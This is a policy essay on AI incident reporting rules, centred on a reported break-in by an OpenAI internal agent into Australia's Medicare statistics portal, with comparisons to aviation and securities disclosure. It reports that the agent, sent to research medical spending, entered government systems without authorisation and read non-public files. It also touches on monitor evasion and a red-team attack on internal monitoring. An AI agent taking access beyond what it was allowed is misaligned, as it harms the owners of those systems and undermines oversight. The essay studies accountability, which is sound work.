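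The reporting deadline should run from when any employee or contractor recognises the behaviour, even if no manager has heard about it. Companies can fairly object that first impressions are often wrong, so the first notice could be a few lines long and the company could withdraw it. A worse problem is that the deadline never starts for a lab that doesn't look for incidents. The report should therefore give the date of the event as well as the date someone recognised it, so that a regulator can see which labs routinely take months to notice incidents.

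Outsiders can sometimes check the discovery date a company reports, too. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents on the German wiki stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site. The researchers who found the edits inferred that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. A company that gave regulators a much later date would have to explain the difference.

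A disclosure system would need to report the number of runs behind every count, including counts of zero. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). How reassuring this is depends on how many transcripts Anthropic checked. If a lab finds no break-ins in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. Finding none in 300 runs therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%, and a 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 break-ins in a million runs.

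The register would hold each promise word for word, with its date and an agreed test of whether the company had kept it. If a government described an agreement with the labs, the labs would have a couple of weeks to dispute it. Under this rule, they would have had to confirm or correct Rishi Sunak's account of the 2023 testing agreement before the end of that November. OpenAI would have had to define which machines and which years its 20% computing pledge covered.

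Interim reports should stick to what the records show, such as dates, alerts and targets, and leave motives and causes to the final report. Later changes would go into a log with the old text beside the new. A company should face no penalty for correcting an honest mistake, or it will be tempted to leave it uncorrected.

The independent checker, not the lab, should choose which logs to read. Employees who deal with the checker need a written list of what they may share without asking permission. If the lab dismissed one of them within, say, a year of that contact, it would have to show the checker its evidence for the dismissal in private. Under that rule, someone outside OpenAI could have judged its reasons for the firings of October 2026.

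### A worked example: the Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's break-ins is a good test of these rules because emails and text messages date most of the steps. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian agency and failed. It then turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The agent broke in on 18 June 2026 American time, early on 19 June in Canberra.

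Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. (The dates below are Australian.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September, after a phone call with Altman.

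The public waited 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to tell the agency, and Australian officials took the last 14 to tell the public. The knowledge lag, from when OpenAI noticed to when the public was told, was therefore at least 43 days, and the government was responsible for about a third of it.

The table fills in a report of the kind proposed here.

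| Field | Entry | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Date of discovery | 12 August at the latest | By 12 August | The month, by 29 September; the date, by 1 December |
| Notice to the affected agency | 10 September, to a public inbox | 10 September | The month, by 29 September |
| The model's task | Research on medical spending | By 12 August, presumably | By 1 December |
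| What it reached | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files; it also wrote a small test file | By 10 September | "Public and non-public files", on 24 September; details later |
| Personal information | None accessed, according to OpenAI's review | By 10 September | 24 September |
| Other Australian government sites | At least five | Unclear | A possibility on 24 September; a sixth site by 10 October |
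| Alerts at the time | Blank | Unclear | Apparently never |
| Similar intrusions per million runs | Blank | Unclear | Apparently never |
| Independent check of OpenAI's logs | Blank | Not applicable | Apparently never |

The first news reports were mostly right about the facts they had. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) could have alarmed people who read only the headline, but it included Albanese's statement that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* already mentioned the non-public files, and The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’* (2026) reported that other government systems might be affected. A few days later, Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) described the portal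 as containing private information, while the Associated Press timeline carried by ABC News described its contents as aggregate data. The confusion is understandable, since the agent did read non-public files, but those files contained program settings, not patients' records.

OpenAI's own notice may have caused more trouble than the press did. It described a "security vulnerability" and said a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". Someone sorting tip-offs could easily have mistaken this for a helpful bug report. The email did explain that the model had used the flaw to read files and write one of its own, but a form with the question "Did your model enter without permission?" would have been much harder to misread.

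On 16 September OpenAI published its new disclosure procedure and reports on six incidents, but left out the portal incident, which it had known about for at least five weeks. Leaving it out was defensible for a short time, because Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before and needed to fix it. But OpenAI could have listed an incident affecting an unnamed public body and published the details later.

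If the rules had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia and a regulator within three days of discovery, counted from 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. If they had also required a public interim report within 30 days, the public would have heard by 11 September, only 13 days sooner than it did and still 84 days after the break-in. Most of those 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that part of the wait.

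OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timeliness and method. It also criticized the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious hackers rather than for an agent doing research.

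The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, but at first published only the recommendations and withheld the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported in its headline that Australia would "require" incident reporting, but the recommendation it quotes is that the government "consider" it.

### Regular reports on internal models

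An incident report comes only after something goes wrong. Before June 2026, Australian officials had no particular reason to know that OpenAI was giving agents without the usual safeguards access to the internet. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report regularly on models that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining the computers that train new models. Their definition includes models that customers can also use, which makes sense because much of the danger comes from what the model can access inside the lab.

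Charnock and colleagues would have each lab report what share of its internal computing for running models goes to these systems, and roughly how many employees can use them. Labs would also disclose which uses they prohibit and whether they have tried to make a model consistently fool its monitors. They would report scores on two tests of research and programming ability after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The scores are probably the least useful item because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, the best models may soon reach the top of both tests. The question about fooling monitors is much more valuable.

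Publishing some of this information could do harm. News of a sudden shift of computing power towards internal use might push competitors to speed up, and a detailed description of the monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. They concede that this can't fully protect a lab from embarrassment if a regulator finds its practices worrying, but that is a poor reason to withhold the details from the regulator. Outside scrutiny can also help the lab. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

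### Confidential reports, as in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same crash on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The United States responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes in confidence.

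Aviation safety reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The best argument for this design is that it brings out near misses that no investigator would have known to ask about. The system has received more than two million reports, and people would be unlikely to confess at that rate to an agency that could ground them. The number of lives it has saved is harder to establish, because aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved over the decades in which American airlines became far safer. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

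A regulator can also have excellent data and not act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents, then examined existing records for October 2021 to December 2024. It counted 85 times when a helicopter and an airliner had come extremely close, among about 944,000 airline take-offs and landings, or roughly nine per 100,000. AI reporting lacks this kind of count with a denominator. The FAA could have found the pattern before the collision and moved the helicopter route, but it didn't.

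### Public filings, as in securities law

Publicly traded American companies must announce a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must amend the filing when they learn missing facts. The attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety. Investors, competitors and reporters get the same text at the same time, and a company that misleads them can face fines and lawsuits. Advocates of public filing can reasonably argue that thousands of motivated readers will catch more than a small government office would.

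Investors seem to value compulsory disclosure. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) examines a law that extended reporting rules to many more American companies. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5% to 22.1% relative to companies that the rules already covered. This suggests that the filings contained useful information, but not that they were complete or always true. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined four technology companies for playing down hacks of their systems. One, Unisys, had described the risk of such attacks as hypothetical although it knew that two had happened.

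Materiality to investors would be a bad trigger for AI disclosures. The Medicare break-in did little damage and might not have interested an investor. The four-day deadline also starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, so a slow decision delays the report, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay.

### Independent investigation

The NTSB can demand records. It usually publishes the basic facts of an accident within about a month and its conclusions a year or more later. Since it doesn't regulate airlines, it can blame the regulator, as it did after the Washington collision. But it can't force anyone to carry out its recommendations, and it investigates only accidents it knows about.

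The United States tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, examined how Chinese hackers stole American officials' email from Microsoft's cloud in 2023. Microsoft published an explanation of the cause that September and admitted to the board in November that it was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Without an outside investigator, the public might have gone on believing the original explanation. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

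A government can combine several designs, as aviation does with confidential reports and public investigations. For AI, the best basis seems to be a public filing after a short fixed delay, because the Australian case shows that a government recipient, like a company, can delay the release of information. Confidential reporting would suit individual employees and near misses. Investigators could take the few worst cases each year, if a law let them demand records and made the investigators hard to fire.

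### Trade secrets and security

Nothing in the Medicare table would help a competitor build a better model. Companies have a stronger case for keeping agents' private reasoning secret, because it might reveal something about how the agents were trained, but an independent checker could read it under a confidentiality agreement.

Security is a more serious objection, and the best argument for telling a government first came on 5 December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

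Withholding the methods is clearly right. Services Australia could close a hole in one website fairly quickly, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes much longer. Both labs have brought forward their own switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, but even they expect to finish only in the first half of 2027. Publishing everything at once would have given attackers months to use the methods against anyone who had not yet switched.

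The case also shows that partial disclosure can do harm. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies declared on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. One of the three, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets. The labs' statement cleared up some of the confusion three days later, but it would have been better to agree on one text beforehand.

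The labs' reasons for withholding the discovery dates are less obvious. They wrote that they had found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them "promptly", but nobody outside the labs can check whether the reporting was prompt without the dates. A rival government might be able to use a date to infer something about how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses. In that case, the labs could give the dates to a regulator for publication once most systems have switched. A rule that allows secrecy should generally require the company to set an end date and ask again if it needs longer.

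Telling the government first also means telling an intelligence agency, which may want to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it. That worry looks small here because the National Security Agency publicly urged people to switch.

### Too many reports

A lab should report each actual intrusion into somebody else's system individually, and report failed attempts to leave a test environment as a total, along with the number of runs, because there could be too many to read one by one. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in ten million out of two billion runs entered somebody else's system. That would produce 200 reports, which a small office could read. If one run in a thousand included a failed attempt to leave a test environment, reporting each of those runs would add two million more.

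Companies sometimes report too much when they are unsure what a rule covers. Within months of the SEC's cyberattack disclosure rule taking effect, an SEC official asked companies to keep incidents they hadn't yet judged material out of the section meant for material ones. Clear categories would prevent some of this overreporting.

Finding incidents probably costs more than reporting them. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, reports that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day. That would be over $180 million a year. OpenAI can presumably afford it, but a small developer could not, so a duty to search old logs should depend on how many agents a company runs.

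### Legal exposure and candour

California's lawsuit has already given labs a reason to say less in public, and Australia may give them another. Its government accepted a recommendation to look at options for making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents. If reporting is also compulsory, a lab would have to send the authorities evidence that it may have committed a crime, and its first notices would probably become even vaguer than OpenAI's email.

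Aviation offers a partial model, because American courts can't use the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, though the underlying facts remain available. An AI law could similarly protect a company's early analysis but not its logs, and reduce the penalty if the company reports promptly and accurately. The penalty for a false report should be much larger than the penalty for the incident itself.

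The comparison with aviation is limited because the waiver mainly protects individuals who could lose their livelihood over one mistake, whereas an AI lab is a large company that chose to run the test. The lab deserves less protection than its engineers, who deserve something close to what a pilot gets.

### Capture of the regulator

A regulator that depends on companies for its information and staff may start to adopt their views. The FAA had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert didn't work on most 737 MAXs, but told the FAA only after the first crash. The missing alert was not the main cause of the crashes, but the delay shows that a regulator may not hear promptly about a known fault, even in an industry known for safety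 reporting.

Australia's plans carry some of this risk. PM&C recommends exploring secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies, which would give officials technical knowledge they badly need. It also recommends encouraging the companies to do research in Australia so that the government has more leverage over them. But if Australia hosts a lab's research centre, it also has more to lose by fining that lab.

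A public list of every report received, with the dates of the event, its discovery and the filing, would let outsiders see whether the regulator was ignoring late reports. Temporarily barring officials who had handled a lab's reports from going to work for that lab would also help. An independent investigator remains the best safeguard, provided that it can also examine the regulator.

### Would leaks and journalism still be needed?

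Securities law has required American companies to publish audited accounts for decades, yet employees and journalists still uncover much of the fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large companies. Employees exposed 17% of them and the media 13%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. A later paper by the same researchers, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected. AI labs are newer and their records are harder to read, so compulsory reports probably would not do better there.

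Leaks also help disclosure rules deter concealment by raising the chance that a company gets caught. Take a hypothetical lab that would save $20 million in lost business by hiding an incident, with a 30% chance that the truth comes out. If the lab cares only about money, the expected penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter it, so the fine would need to be at least about $67 million (20 divided by 0.3). If better protection for sources raised the chance to 60%, about $33 million would be enough. In this example, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even if discovery were certain.

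In Australia, outsiders were useful even though OpenAI had reported the break-in and the government had announced it. An Australian broadcaster obtained OpenAI's email, and a senator's request led to the release of messages showing when the break-in was discovered. Those messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready. Officials who receive a confidential report can have their own reasons to delay, and a law that protects only people who talk to officials provides no outside check on those officials.

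Today, a journalist who hears that an AI agent broke into a company has to establish what happened from anonymous sources, and the lab may truthfully reply that no rule required it to say anything. Under a good disclosure system, the journalist could look the incident up in a public list of filings. If it was missing after the filing deadline, the lab would have to explain why the source was wrong or why it hadn't filed.
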